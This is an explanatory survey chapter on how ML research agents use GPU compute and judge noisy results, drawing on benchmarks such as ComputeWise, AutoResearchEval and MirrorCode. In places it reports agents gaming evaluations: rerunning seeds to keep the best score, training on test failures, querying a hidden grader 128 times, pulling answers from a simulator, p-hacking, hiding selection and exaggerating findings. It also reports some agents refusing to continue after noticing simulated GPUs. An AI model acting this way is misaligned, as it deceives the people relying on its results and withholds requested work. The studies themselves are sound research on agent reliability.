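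Suppose the engineer has four GPUs, and each run occupies one of them for six hours. The 30 runs of the optimizer comparison (two optimizers, five learning rates, three seeds) take eight rounds, or 48 hours. The engineer could instead finish in 24 hours by running each of the ten settings once, which takes three rounds, and then running two more seeds of only the best learning rate for each optimizer, which takes one more round.

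The shorter plan keeps its GPUs busy 88% of the time, against 94% for the full set of 30 runs, because only two of the four GPUs have work in the third round. Someone who looked only at GPU utilization would choose the full set, which takes twice as long. However, a single seed can make the wrong learning rate look best, so the engineer has to judge whether saving a day with the shorter plan is worth that risk.

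### Nine optimizers on four GPUs

Benchmarks for research agents usually score the result an agent reaches and ignore how well it used its GPUs. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Salesforce, measures how long an agent takes to reach a correct answer. It uses time because the agent holds its GPUs until it answers, and a reserved GPU costs the same whether it is idle, doing useful work or doing unnecessary work.

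One of the nine tasks is close to the team lead's question. The agent has four GPUs and must decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. A candidate passes if it takes at most 25% longer to train than the baseline and its loss at step 1,000 is at least 0.005 lower. The files provide 50 training runs, five for the baseline and five for each candidate. Each run takes between 68 and 142 minutes, and all 50 take 70.6 GPU-hours in total.

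The first half hour of training is enough to tell that eight of the nine candidates can't pass. A careful engineer would stop those eight then and finish only the baseline and the remaining candidate. This plan uses 15.4 GPU-hours and can be completed in 4.0 hours.

Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, trained every optimizer to the end. It got the right answer but took 19.0 hours. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, but the answer needed only about a fifth of the 76 GPU-hours that the agent held. The agent's tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. At that rate, an hour on all four GPUs costs about $28, so Opus could have used ten times as many tokens on planning and still saved money if the run had been one hour shorter.

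Some of the excess is debatable. The task files request five runs of every optimizer, which an agent could reasonably treat as an instruction. Pakhomov and colleagues calculate that an agent could start all five runs of every candidate, stop each one as soon as it could be ruled out from its log, and still finish in 6.5 hours. The 4.0-hour schedule also relies on knowing in advance which candidate will pass, which shortens it by about 9%. Neither point explains 19 hours. Opus was not unusual, since nine of the twelve attempts at this task by various models completed all 50 runs. The fastest attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept the GPUs 98% busy and took 18.1 hours.

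### How the simulation works

A single attempt can occupy four GPUs for most of a day, so hundreds of attempts on real hardware would be very expensive. ComputeWise therefore uses simulated GPUs. When an agent's script sends work to one, the simulator finds a matching run recorded earlier, waits as long as that run took, and returns its numbers. The recorded optimizer runs come from the public code of the NanoGPT speedrun.

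The numbers matter as much as the timing because the agent uses them to decide what to do next. They also determine the right answer to each task in advance. The benchmark divides the time an agent takes to reach a correct, supported answer by the time a careful schedule would take for the same task. A ratio of 1 means the agent matched the schedule. Opus took 19 hours, which is a ratio of 4.8.

The agents used simulated GPUs. Pakhomov and colleagues also ran 194 of the jobs on real GPUs, without an agent, and the recorded timings mostly matched. However, the simulator made agents look slower than they would have on real GPUs when two small evaluations shared a GPU. It slowed each evaluation to 50% of its normal speed, while on a real GPU each kept 82 to 89%. Correcting for this lowered Opus 5.5's typical ratio on one task from 1.41 to 1.23. Some agents also noticed the simulation. Three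 refused to continue after concluding that the GPUs weren't real, and one got the answer from the simulator's interface.

### Idle time and unneeded work

Eight models made 150 attempts without any help. In the 148 attempts whose GPU time the researchers could break down, 52% of that time went to work the answer needed, 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26%. This split varies a great deal between tasks. Among the 125 attempts with a valid time, the median attempt took 1.44 times as long as a careful schedule. About a quarter took at least twice as long, and nine took more than four times as long.

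| Task | Needed (%) | Unneeded (%) | Idle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a results table from 40 listed evaluations | 71 | 1 | 28 |
| Fill in the same table without a list | 71 | 2 | 28 |
| Fill in a table of 38 evaluations on eight GPUs | 53 | 1 | 46 |
| Find which memory-saving methods lose little accuracy | 23 | 38 | 39 |
| Choose among five optimizers | 66 | 20 | 15 |
| Choose among five optimizers, with other recorded runs | 67 | 20 | 13 |
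| Choose among nine optimizers | 22 | 69 | 9 |
| Find the best of three optimizers, or show that they can't be told apart | 42 | 40 | 17 |
| Choose among seven ways of filtering training data | 70 | 0 | 30 |

In the results tables, the idle time comes mainly from one slow evaluation. The 40 evaluations take 36.1 GPU-hours, or about nine hours on each of four GPUs, and this one takes 8.1 hours. It has to start almost immediately to keep all four GPUs busy, but no file gives its length and the request lists it 36th. Across the three tables, agents started it a median of 3.4 hours in. An agent that starts it then can't finish before 11.5 hours, and the other GPUs run out of work before that. On eight GPUs, some of this loss is unavoidable, because even the careful schedule leaves some GPUs idle while the slow evaluation finishes.

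The same 40 evaluations can also show whether each memory-saving method stays within 2 points of the original model on every workload. The careful schedule needs only 19 evaluations to determine this. It skips the 8.1-hour evaluation because the method it would test has already failed on one that takes 22 minutes.

Agents can also lose time without running anything unnecessary. Opus 5.5 tried the data-filtering task three times and trained the same 16 models each time. The fastest attempt took 1.74 hours and the slowest 3.68. In the slowest attempt, Opus prepared the data with a single CPU process per recipe, and all four GPUs were idle for two hours between batches of training.

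These averages don't estimate how much compute research agents waste in general, because Pakhomov and colleagues tested 28 realistic requests and dropped twelve on which agents wasted too little. One request listed a chain of five sequential training runs after 36 independent runs. They guessed that agents would be slow to start the chain, but all four unaided attempts started it within a minute. Most of the published medians are also based on two or three attempts.

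The comparison is with an ideal schedule, not with an engineer working from the same request. People also waste GPU time. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a company's GPU cluster, in which successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their training loss was already within 0.1% of its lowest value.

### Why reminders and a scheduler didn't fix it

A job scheduler is a program that queues jobs and starts the next one when a GPU becomes free. Pakhomov and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a scheduler in some attempts. In others, they added a sentence to the request asking the agent to keep every GPU busy until all the runs finished.

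Both fixes work on a plain list of jobs. Sonnet assigned fourteen short jobs to the four GPUs in advance, in the order listed, so three GPUs went idle while jobs still waited for the fourth. This took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. The extra sentence reduced the ratio to 1.02, and the scheduler reduced it to 1.08.

On the nine research tasks, both fixes reduced only the waste they targeted. GPUs sat idle while a job was ready to start 5.9% of the time with neither fix, 0.5% with the sentence and 2.6% with the scheduler. They sat idle with nothing left to run about 22% of the time in all three cases. Unneeded work rose from 21.3% to 26.3% with the sentence and to 24.6% with the scheduler. In the nine-optimizer task, three of the six attempts with neither fix launched fewer than 50 runs, while all twelve attempts with a fix launched 49 or 50. An agent that has to keep GPUs busy can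 always do so by running things the question doesn't need, and a scheduler starts whatever the agent submits.

Asking the agent for speed also seems to have had little effect. Fourteen attempts included a sentence asking it to finish as fast as it could, and the eight of these with a valid time had a median ratio of 1.43.

Selection also affects this result, because a task stayed in the benchmark only if at least one model still wasted compute under both fixes. But only two designs failed this condition, compared with twelve that showed too little waste to begin with. This suggests that when agents do waste compute on a research question, reminders often won't stop them.

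### Planning before the first run

Pakhomov and colleagues then built a scaffold that makes the agent write a plan before it launches any jobs. In the plan, the agent quotes the decision rule, names the options, and lists every job the rule could require, with a guess at how long each will take. For each option, the agent also picks the check that could rule it out with the least compute, and the option's other jobs wait until it passes that check. A program starts the jobs, stops any that become unnecessary, and calls the agent only when a result requires judgment.

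In one attempt at the memory-saving question, Sonnet chose two short evaluations to check each method. After thirty minutes, one method had scored 59.96 against the original model's 62.42, which is outside the 2-point limit. A helper agent rejected it seven seconds later, and the program canceled the method's remaining evaluations, including one that takes 8.1 hours. Six methods were ruled out within half an hour. Sonnet answered after 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in one of its attempts without the scaffold.

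The overall measure is the sum of the amounts by which each model's typical ratio on each task exceeded 1. The scaffold cut this sum by 82% across five models, with larger reductions for the three Claude models (about 90%) than for GPT-6 Astra (63%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (48%). An Opus attempt typically cost between $4.60 and $14.89 in tokens. The scaffold saved the Claude models 1.2 to 57 GPU-hours per attempt, worth $8 to $394. With Astra, the tokens cost up to $182.62, so the scaffold may not always pay for itself.

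These gains are probably larger than an engineer would see on new work, since the researchers adjusted the scaffold on the same nine tasks. Every job also used one GPU and was known in advance, whereas in most research the next experiment depends on a result that nobody has yet.

The remaining failures came mostly from the plans. In every plan for the eight-GPU table, the agent underestimated the length of the 8.1-hour evaluation, relative to its other guesses, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. The program's own predictions made this worse, and in 45 of 47 attempts the evaluation was not in the first group of jobs to start. Other plans had no criterion for when the evidence would be sufficient, which depends on how many runs a comparison needs.

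In eleven of twelve attempts at the five-optimizer tasks, the OpenAI models finished the runs of a candidate that had already failed on speed. They noted in their plans that the request asked for "each setup's mean". This is a sensible reading, and an engineer could have checked it by asking the team lead whether anyone wanted the mean of a rejected optimizer.

### Agents on real GPUs

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours to improve published scientific models. The agents frequently left the GPUs idle and often ran experiments one at a time when they could have run them in parallel. GPT-5.4 typically spent the first hour writing one long script that ran more than a hundred experiments, then waited for it to finish without looking at any results.

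Three short sets of instructions raised the average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.4% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4. One set covered running experiments efficiently, while the other two encouraged bolder ideas and hourly self-review. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the three sets separately, so better use of the GPUs may explain only a small part of the gain. *ENPIRE* (2026), a study of agents that train robots, also reports that agents may fail to launch enough parallel training to use their GPUs fully.

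Bugs waste GPU time even when the hardware is busy. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that agents repeatedly fixed the same bugs and often left settings untuned with plenty of compute remaining. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, 46% of the attempted solutions in one autoresearch system hit a bug that had already appeared in the same run. A shared record of known bugs recovered some of the wasted compute.

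Reminders about time and compute use have made some agents perform worse. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested an agent on machine-learning competitions with one GPU. When the agent got a message each time CPU or GPU use fell below 50%, it beat 51.1% of the human entries on average, down from 58.8%. Messages about elapsed time also lowered the score in a separate test, so the interruptions themselves may be part of the cause. Removing the agent's tools for running background jobs made no significant difference.

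GPT-5 performed worse with a tool that let it launch several training runs at once. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that their agent completed 11.2% of the sub-tasks with the tool and 26.5% without it. In one case, the agent assumed that empty logs meant the jobs had failed and canceled three of them after 52 minutes. In another test, an agent sent more than 55 monitoring messages about a stalled run without noticing that the log never changed.

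Newer agents with better software manage compute much better. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. The software ran every job in the background and woke an agent when a result arrived, so the agents were working only about 9% of the time. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1%. The GPU time cost about $10,800, ten times as much as the agents' tokens.

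Even so, the GPUs were reportedly computing for only about 75% of the available hours, partly because each step of reinforcement learning has to wait for the longest attempt in its batch. Neither figure measures how much of the computation was useful, which is hard to establish for a search with no known answer. The last six points of the agents' score, from about 60 to 66, cost about $8,000. That may have been worth the money, because those points brought the model level with the developer's own release.

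Keeping GPUs busy may need little intelligence. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a program without a language model queues the experiments and starts them on a GPU cluster. *AOS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on CPU jobs and found that most of the available gain came from running jobs in parallel. Adjusting the number of parallel jobs as conditions changed had no measurable advantage over a fixed number.

### Getting more from the same compute

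Ordinary software can't decide as easily which runs should continue. *LLMZero* (2026) uses a language model to make this decision. Every 15 minutes, the model compares each training run's curves with those of the best finished run. It stopped 62.1% of the runs early, which saved an estimated 40 to 60% of the GPU time. Stopping early is safe in the nine-optimizer task because the rule determines the result, but here the model has to predict how a curve will end, so some of the canceled runs might have won.

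Agents may already be good at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had a model propose experiments while a separate agent wrote the code, with a budget of 40 GPU-hours per task. Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with 2.3 times less compute (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Each task used one GPU and ran one experiment at a time, so the model never had to decide what to run in parallel.

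The choice of run can matter even when the hardware and time are fixed. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 hours on four GPUs to train a language model from scratch. Opus 5.5 measured the hardware's speed before choosing a model size, used the Muon optimizer, and tied its learning-rate schedule to the clock so that training would finish on time. A published recipe did about twice as much computation on the same machine in 12 hours but produced a worse model, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 14.17 against 12.77 for Opus 5.5. But the recipe wasn't designed for a 12-hour limit, and an engineer who planned around that limit might have come closer.

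The same benchmark also tested how agents divide GPUs among helpers. Agents had to build a program that serves a large model to users, and they were scored on the income it would earn per GPU-hour. When instructed to use helper agents, GPT-6.1 Sol kept all the GPUs for itself and gave its 18 helpers CPU-only work. Because every GPU test had to go through the main agent, it completed 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when working alone, and the income fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus 5.5 gave each helper that was testing code its own GPU, and its income rose from $7.31 to $10.32. Each figure comes from a single run, but GPT-6.1 Sol's notes from its run support this explanation because they reserve all GPU work for the main agent.

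## Telling a real effect from noise

Suppose the engineer fixes a bug in the Muon run and trains again, and Muon's loss now ends 0.005 below AdamW's, the margin a candidate needed in ComputeWise's nine-optimizer task. With a different seed, the same two programs might give a gap of 0.009 or no gap. One run of the test is enough to judge the `kernS` fix, but one training run gives only one of the many results the same code could produce.

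### Why the same code gives different results

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss varies with each of the two things a seed controls, the starting parameters and the order of the data. Across five runs per setup of a 300-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

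Two independent errors of those sizes would combine to about 0.0105, so the two sources don't simply add up. This is probably because training amplifies small differences. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so runs that differ slightly at the start drift apart. The paper cites earlier work in which a small instability was enough to cause most of the spread.

Hardware can introduce small differences between runs even when the seed stays the same. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. When many chips add up their gradients, the order can vary from run to run.

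An engineer can also change the seed without changing everything it should control. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results from groups of three seeds, but notes that all three runs in a group used the data in the same order because the seed was never passed to the shuffling code. The reported spread is therefore probably too small.

The test set also adds noise. If a model answers about half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training small models with reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) describes a version of a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500, where much of its apparent lead over other versions disappeared.

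Running more seeds reduces the noise from seed variation but not the noise from a small test set, which takes more questions to reduce. For pretraining loss, the test set usually adds less noise than the seeds because it contains so much text. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) separated the two sources for a 50-million-parameter model and found that seeds caused nearly all of the total variation (s = 0.0027).

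### How large the spread is

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed, and for several weeks they blamed their training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting between datasets and recipes, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

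Other properties of the same three models differed little. All three reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. The noise in a comparison therefore depends on what the engineer measures as well as on the training.

Pretraining loss usually varies much less than benchmark accuracy. The table gives some measured values of s and the number of runs each optimizer would need for a reliable comparison, calculated below. The 1.5-billion-parameter row is from *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which used three different samples of training data instead of three seeds on the same data.

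| Training | Repeats | s | Runs per arm to detect a gap of 0.005 in loss, or 5 points in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M parameters, 200M tokens | 5 | 0.0082 (loss) | 43 |
| 50M parameters, 6B tokens | 5 | 0.0027 (loss) | 5 |
| 1.5B parameters, 1B distinct tokens, several batch sizes | 3 | 0.0002 to 0.0032 (loss) | 1 to 7 |
| Fine-tuning a 36B model to reason in Greek | 3 | 4.4 points (accuracy) | 13 |

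The original Muon run's loss was 3% above the baseline. At a loss of about 3, that is a gap of 0.09, more than ten times the largest s for loss in the table. A change of seed would almost never produce such a gap, so the engineer was right to look for a bug. The new gap of 0.005 is much harder to interpret.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the engineer trains n models with each optimizer. Each group of n runs is called an arm. The average of an arm has a spread of s/√n, compared with s for a single run. The difference between the two arms' averages has a spread of s√(2/n), called its standard error.

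If the optimizers are really equally good, the measured difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. The engineer can therefore require a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. But a real advantage of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. To detect a real advantage 80% of the time, the engineer needs it to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest gap d that the experiment can reliably detect is then

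d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n).

Solving for n, and writing z_a for 1.96 and z_b for 0.84, gives

n = 2(z_a + z_b)²(s/d)².

Stricter standards mean larger values of z. At 5% significance and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect), the formula gives about 15.7 × (s/d)² runs per arm. Halving the gap d roughly quadruples the number of runs, so each arm needs 4 runs if the gap is twice as large as s, 16 if it equals s, and 63 if it is half as large.

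Detecting a gap of 0.005 takes five runs per arm with the 50-million-parameter model, whose s is 0.0027. At six hours each, the ten runs take 60 GPU-hours. With the 300-million-parameter model, whose s is 0.0082, detecting the same gap takes 86 runs, which would occupy the engineer's four GPUs for five and a half days. The planned three seeds per setting can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 2.3 times s, which is 0.006 for the 50-million-parameter model.

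Verma applies the formula to accuracy scores with an s of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Many papers report gains of about 2 points, but few have close to 99 runs.

The formula assumes that the engineer knows s, but in practice they have to estimate it. A test that allows for this needs about six runs per arm when the formula gives four. Three runs give a very unreliable estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their s of 4.4 points could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Since n grows with the square of s, the top of that range requires about 145 times as many runs as the bottom. In two environments of *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, the first three runs happened to agree closely and the next 17 showed a wider spread.

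An engineer who can't do more runs can try to reduce s. In one of Verma's comparisons, a 4-bit number format gave about a third of the spread of a 16-bit one, so the same claim needed six or seven runs instead of 56. Pairing runs by seed also helps. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares a new method with the baseline within each of three seeds. The baseline's average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, but the gain over it was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test in the same study, the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so its sign was uncertain.

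Sometimes the engineer doesn't need this much evidence. If Muon and AdamW were equally easy to use, picking the one with the lower average loss would be sensible, since a wrong choice between two nearly equal optimizers does little harm. The engineer should require more evidence if switching takes weeks of work or if the team will base its next ten experiments on the answer.

### The best of twenty useless changes

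Hill-climbing makes the problem worse, because it keeps the best of many results. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to a training recipe, runs each one once, and compares the results with a baseline it has measured many times. If none of the changes has any effect, each result is a random draw around the baseline. Each change has a 16% chance of looking better than the baseline by more than one standard deviation, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 97%. On average, the best one looks about 1.9 standard deviations better.

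With an s of 0.0027, that is a gain of 0.005, the same as the gap between Muon and AdamW. The apparent gain grows with the number of attempts, reaching almost 3.9 times s for the best of 10,000 useless changes, about as many runs as Prime Intellect's agents made in the speedrun. The track those agents worked on requires results to clear a statistical noise floor, which Prime Intellect says is meant to prevent "seed hacking", or winning with a lucky seed.

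The simplest protection is to run the winner again. A useless change has no advantage in a fresh run, so its expected gain falls from 1.9 s to zero. The engineer should judge the winner by the new runs alone, because averaging one new run with the lucky one still leaves an expected gain of more than 0.9 s. This bias is usually called the winner's curse, which gives *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) its title.

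If a change happens to suit the particular questions in the test set, rerunning the test won't reveal it, because the questions stay the same. Detecting this requires a held-out test, a set of questions that played no part in choosing the winning change. In a benchmark from Bespoke Labs, agents work on 29 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours and see only validation scores, while hidden tests determine their grade.

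*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows that a lead in an early comparison may not hold on new tasks. Three modified versions of a small coding agent led their first comparisons, which had 96 runs per version. On new tasks, two of them did slightly worse than the original, by 0.35 and 0.39 points. The third gained 4.10 points. That gain was large relative to run-to-run noise but too inconsistent across repositories to pass the study's test, so the study doesn't call it an improvement.

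An engineer who can't rerun experiments can still require stronger evidence. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a task in which a supervisor tells an agent to report only one of 12 experiments, the one with a p-value of 0.031. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. If none of the 12 experiments has a real effect, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 46%. The usual correction divides 0.05 by 12, which gives a threshold of 0.0042, and 0.031 is far above it.

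### What agents do with noisy results

Agents' logs contain every experiment, so researchers can check whether agents interpret their own results correctly. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, did this for 119 existing runs, including eight attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun. On the speedrun, 16% of the results that agents called improvements beat the best result so far, compared with 1% of those they called failures. Their judgments were much better than guesses, but they claimed improvements several times too often. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since rerunning the same configuration changed the loss by more than most changes of configuration did.

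On Chip-Bench, where agents improve a hardware design, the agents' verdicts on their results were nearly useless. Results they called improvements beat the best so far 29% of the time, compared with 31% for results they didn't comment on. This standard is demanding, since an agent might mean only that a result beat the baseline, but agents also acted on their verdicts. In the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that wasn't real. Building on false improvements wastes compute and leaves the agent with a recipe full of changes that do nothing.

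Agents sometimes exploit noise to raise their scores. Shi and colleagues also examined 91 runs in which an agent had ten hours and one H100 to improve a small language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules, but in three of the four cases where they did, they reran one recipe with other seeds and kept the best score. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke them more often, mostly by checking which test questions the model got wrong and writing training examples to cover them. The test then no longer measures how well the model does on new questions.

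*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes similar behavior in InnovationEval, a case study. Agents launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Agents don't always behave this way. In the six-day trials that the next section covers, they gave up attractive claims in favor of negative results, though some of those results rested on too little data. Their behavior is hard to predict. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to p-hack (try different analyses until one gives a low p-value) in one setting but did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another. The study proposes rerunning the agent on random parts of the data to see how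 often it picks an analysis because the result looks good, then using that to correct the reported p-value.

### AutoResearchEval

The broadest evidence on whether agents check their claims comes from AutoResearchEval, which Fei, Liu and colleagues introduced in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026). It has 100 tasks based on published work in seven scientific fields, and 30 of them have a numerical target. The agent receives a summary of what scientists knew beforehand and the open question, but not the method or the findings. It then works alone through the whole project, from forming a hypothesis and searching the literature to running experiments, writing a report and reviewing it.

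Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini. Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, logs and data then labeled all 800 runs. On 50 runs that experts had also labeled, 85% of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and the judge caught 81% of the failures the experts had found.

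| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work and didn't fix it | 82.5% |
| It exaggerated its findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion didn't follow from its experiments | 77.5% |
| Its code differed from the method it described | 72.1% |
| It tested a model on data of its own making, or relied on another shortcut | 69.0% |
| It made claims that nobody could trace to its code or logs | 60.5% |
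| It drew conclusions without significance tests or error bars | 51.9% |

Crashes, broken commands and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of failures. Most of the agents could produce working code and a finished report, which is roughly what a GitHub issue tests, but the report often didn't match the results. Fei and colleagues point out that the agent's own files already contained the evidence against most of the false claims. The agent never compared its claims with those files.

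In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, while the agent itself expected more than 60%. Comparing Muon with a badly tuned AdamW is the same mistake. In its review, the agent wrote that the network, its baseline, was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network, but it opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure instead.

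An agent that can run significance tests also has to notice when it has too little data for them. In one case, GLM-5.2 compared agencies that rate companies on environmental and social performance, using 17 ratings of five companies. Some pairs of agencies had only two companies in common, and the agent reported perfect correlations between them. Any two points lie on a straight line, so those correlations carry no information. The agent then calculated a confidence interval from the five companies, which made the result look more precise than it was.

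Agents also used the test set to select their results. While building detectors for network attacks, GLM-5.2 wrote a program that sent different cutoffs to the hidden grader and kept whichever scored best. The logs contain 128 calls to the grader. The detectors were genuine, but much of their lead over the published result came from choosing the cutoff on data that should have stayed hidden.

Fei and colleagues conclude that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking their work against their findings and changing course when it fails. They attribute this to the models, not the scaffolds, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. This is plausible, but six of the eight used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and the study didn't test a scaffold that blocks a report until the agent has fixed the flaws the agent itself has listed.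 Such a rule, which they suggest, could prevent many of the failures in the table's first row, though an agent might respond by listing fewer flaws.

Better models did somewhat better, with Opus 4.8 averaging 14 kinds of failure per run and Qwen3.7-Max averaging 18. The gap was much wider for invented results, which appeared in 3 of Opus 4.8's 100 runs and 36 of Qwen's. Stronger models have come out since. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because each combination attempted each task only once, the judge makes mistakes, and the study doesn't report the judge's accuracy on each pattern. Most of the tasks are also far from language-model training. Because nobody has applied the same 45 patterns to human researchers' work, the study can't show that agents are worse than people.

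### What human researchers do

People who build AI systems also rely on single runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that most papers on agents report a score from one run per task. That score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points could be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates, for one task, that detecting an upgrade to the underlying model takes about 21 runs of each version and telling different agents apart takes 39 to 113.

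When large training runs are not repeated, the reason is usually cost. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) acknowledges running each experiment once for this reason. To estimate the noise, it repeated only the last 10% of one run with three different sets of data, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This check is sensible and takes little compute, but it probably understates the true spread because the three versions shared the first 90% of their training and had little time to diverge.

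People also choose among analyses, knowingly or not. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) draws on a study in which 42 research teams analyzed the same data on immigration and reached different estimates, partly in line with their political views. AI agents with different assigned personas reproduced 72% of the ideological gap in estimates. Each analysis could be defensible, so a reviewer who reads only one may find nothing wrong. A team of people might try a handful of analyses in a month, while an agent can try hundreds in an afternoon and report the one that looks best.

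## Keeping a research project on course for days

The optimizer project will take the engineer about two weeks, and most decisions in it depend on earlier ones. The project is long, meaning it takes many steps, and open, meaning the engineer has to work out the goal or the test of success along the way. Many tasks are only one or the other. Rewriting the team's data-loading program in a faster language is long but not open, because the new program should do what the old one does. Deciding whether the optimizer is worth a week of work is open but might take an hour.

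### How mistakes add up

Suppose each step of a project depends on the one before, and the engineer gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance of getting every step right is about 60% for a ten-step project and 0.6% for a 100-step project, so a long project would almost always fail.

Checking the work changes this a great deal. Let p be the chance of getting a step right and q the chance of noticing a mistake. An engineer who notices a mistake redoes the step, and otherwise moves on. Each try is right with probability p, wrong and unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), or wrong and noticed with probability (1 − p)q. Only a noticed mistake leads to another try, so the chance that a step is right when the engineer moves on is

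p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.8, this is 0.95/0.96, or about 99%.

| Share of mistakes noticed | Chance that 10 steps are all right | Chance that 100 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% |

Noticing 80% of mistakes helps about as much as making 80% fewer, but the engineer also has to notice them early and act on them. An engineer who makes a mistake in step 2 has to redo one step if they notice it immediately, but nine if they notice it only after step 10. In most AutoResearchEval runs, the agents failed to act on the mistakes they noticed.

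A project can also fail when every step is right, because the approach was poor. The remedy is to backtrack, which means dropping the work and returning to an earlier choice. Suppose each approach to a question has a 30% chance of working, and one day is enough to find out. An engineer who spends six days on the first approach succeeds 30% of the time. If the approaches are independent, an engineer who drops each failed approach after a day and tries another succeeds within six days 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶).

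### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has tasks that are very long but not open-ended. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, compression tools and programming language interpreters. The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also has the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access.

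To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of its hundreds or thousands of tests. An agent can run most of the tests any number of times while it works, but an average of 34% stay hidden until the end, according to Epoch AI, so it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. An agent that gets each of 1,000 independent behaviors right 99.9% of the time would pass only 37% of the time.

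One of the programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Strictly, the task remains unsolved, because the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, on a little-used command for editing dates. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

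At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Even the failed rebuilds typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI's leaderboard now uses only the 15 larger programs, each in two languages (usually Go and the much rarer Ada), and allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. Its scores aren't comparable with those from the launch. Several stronger models have come out since June, so 56% is probably well below what agents can do now.

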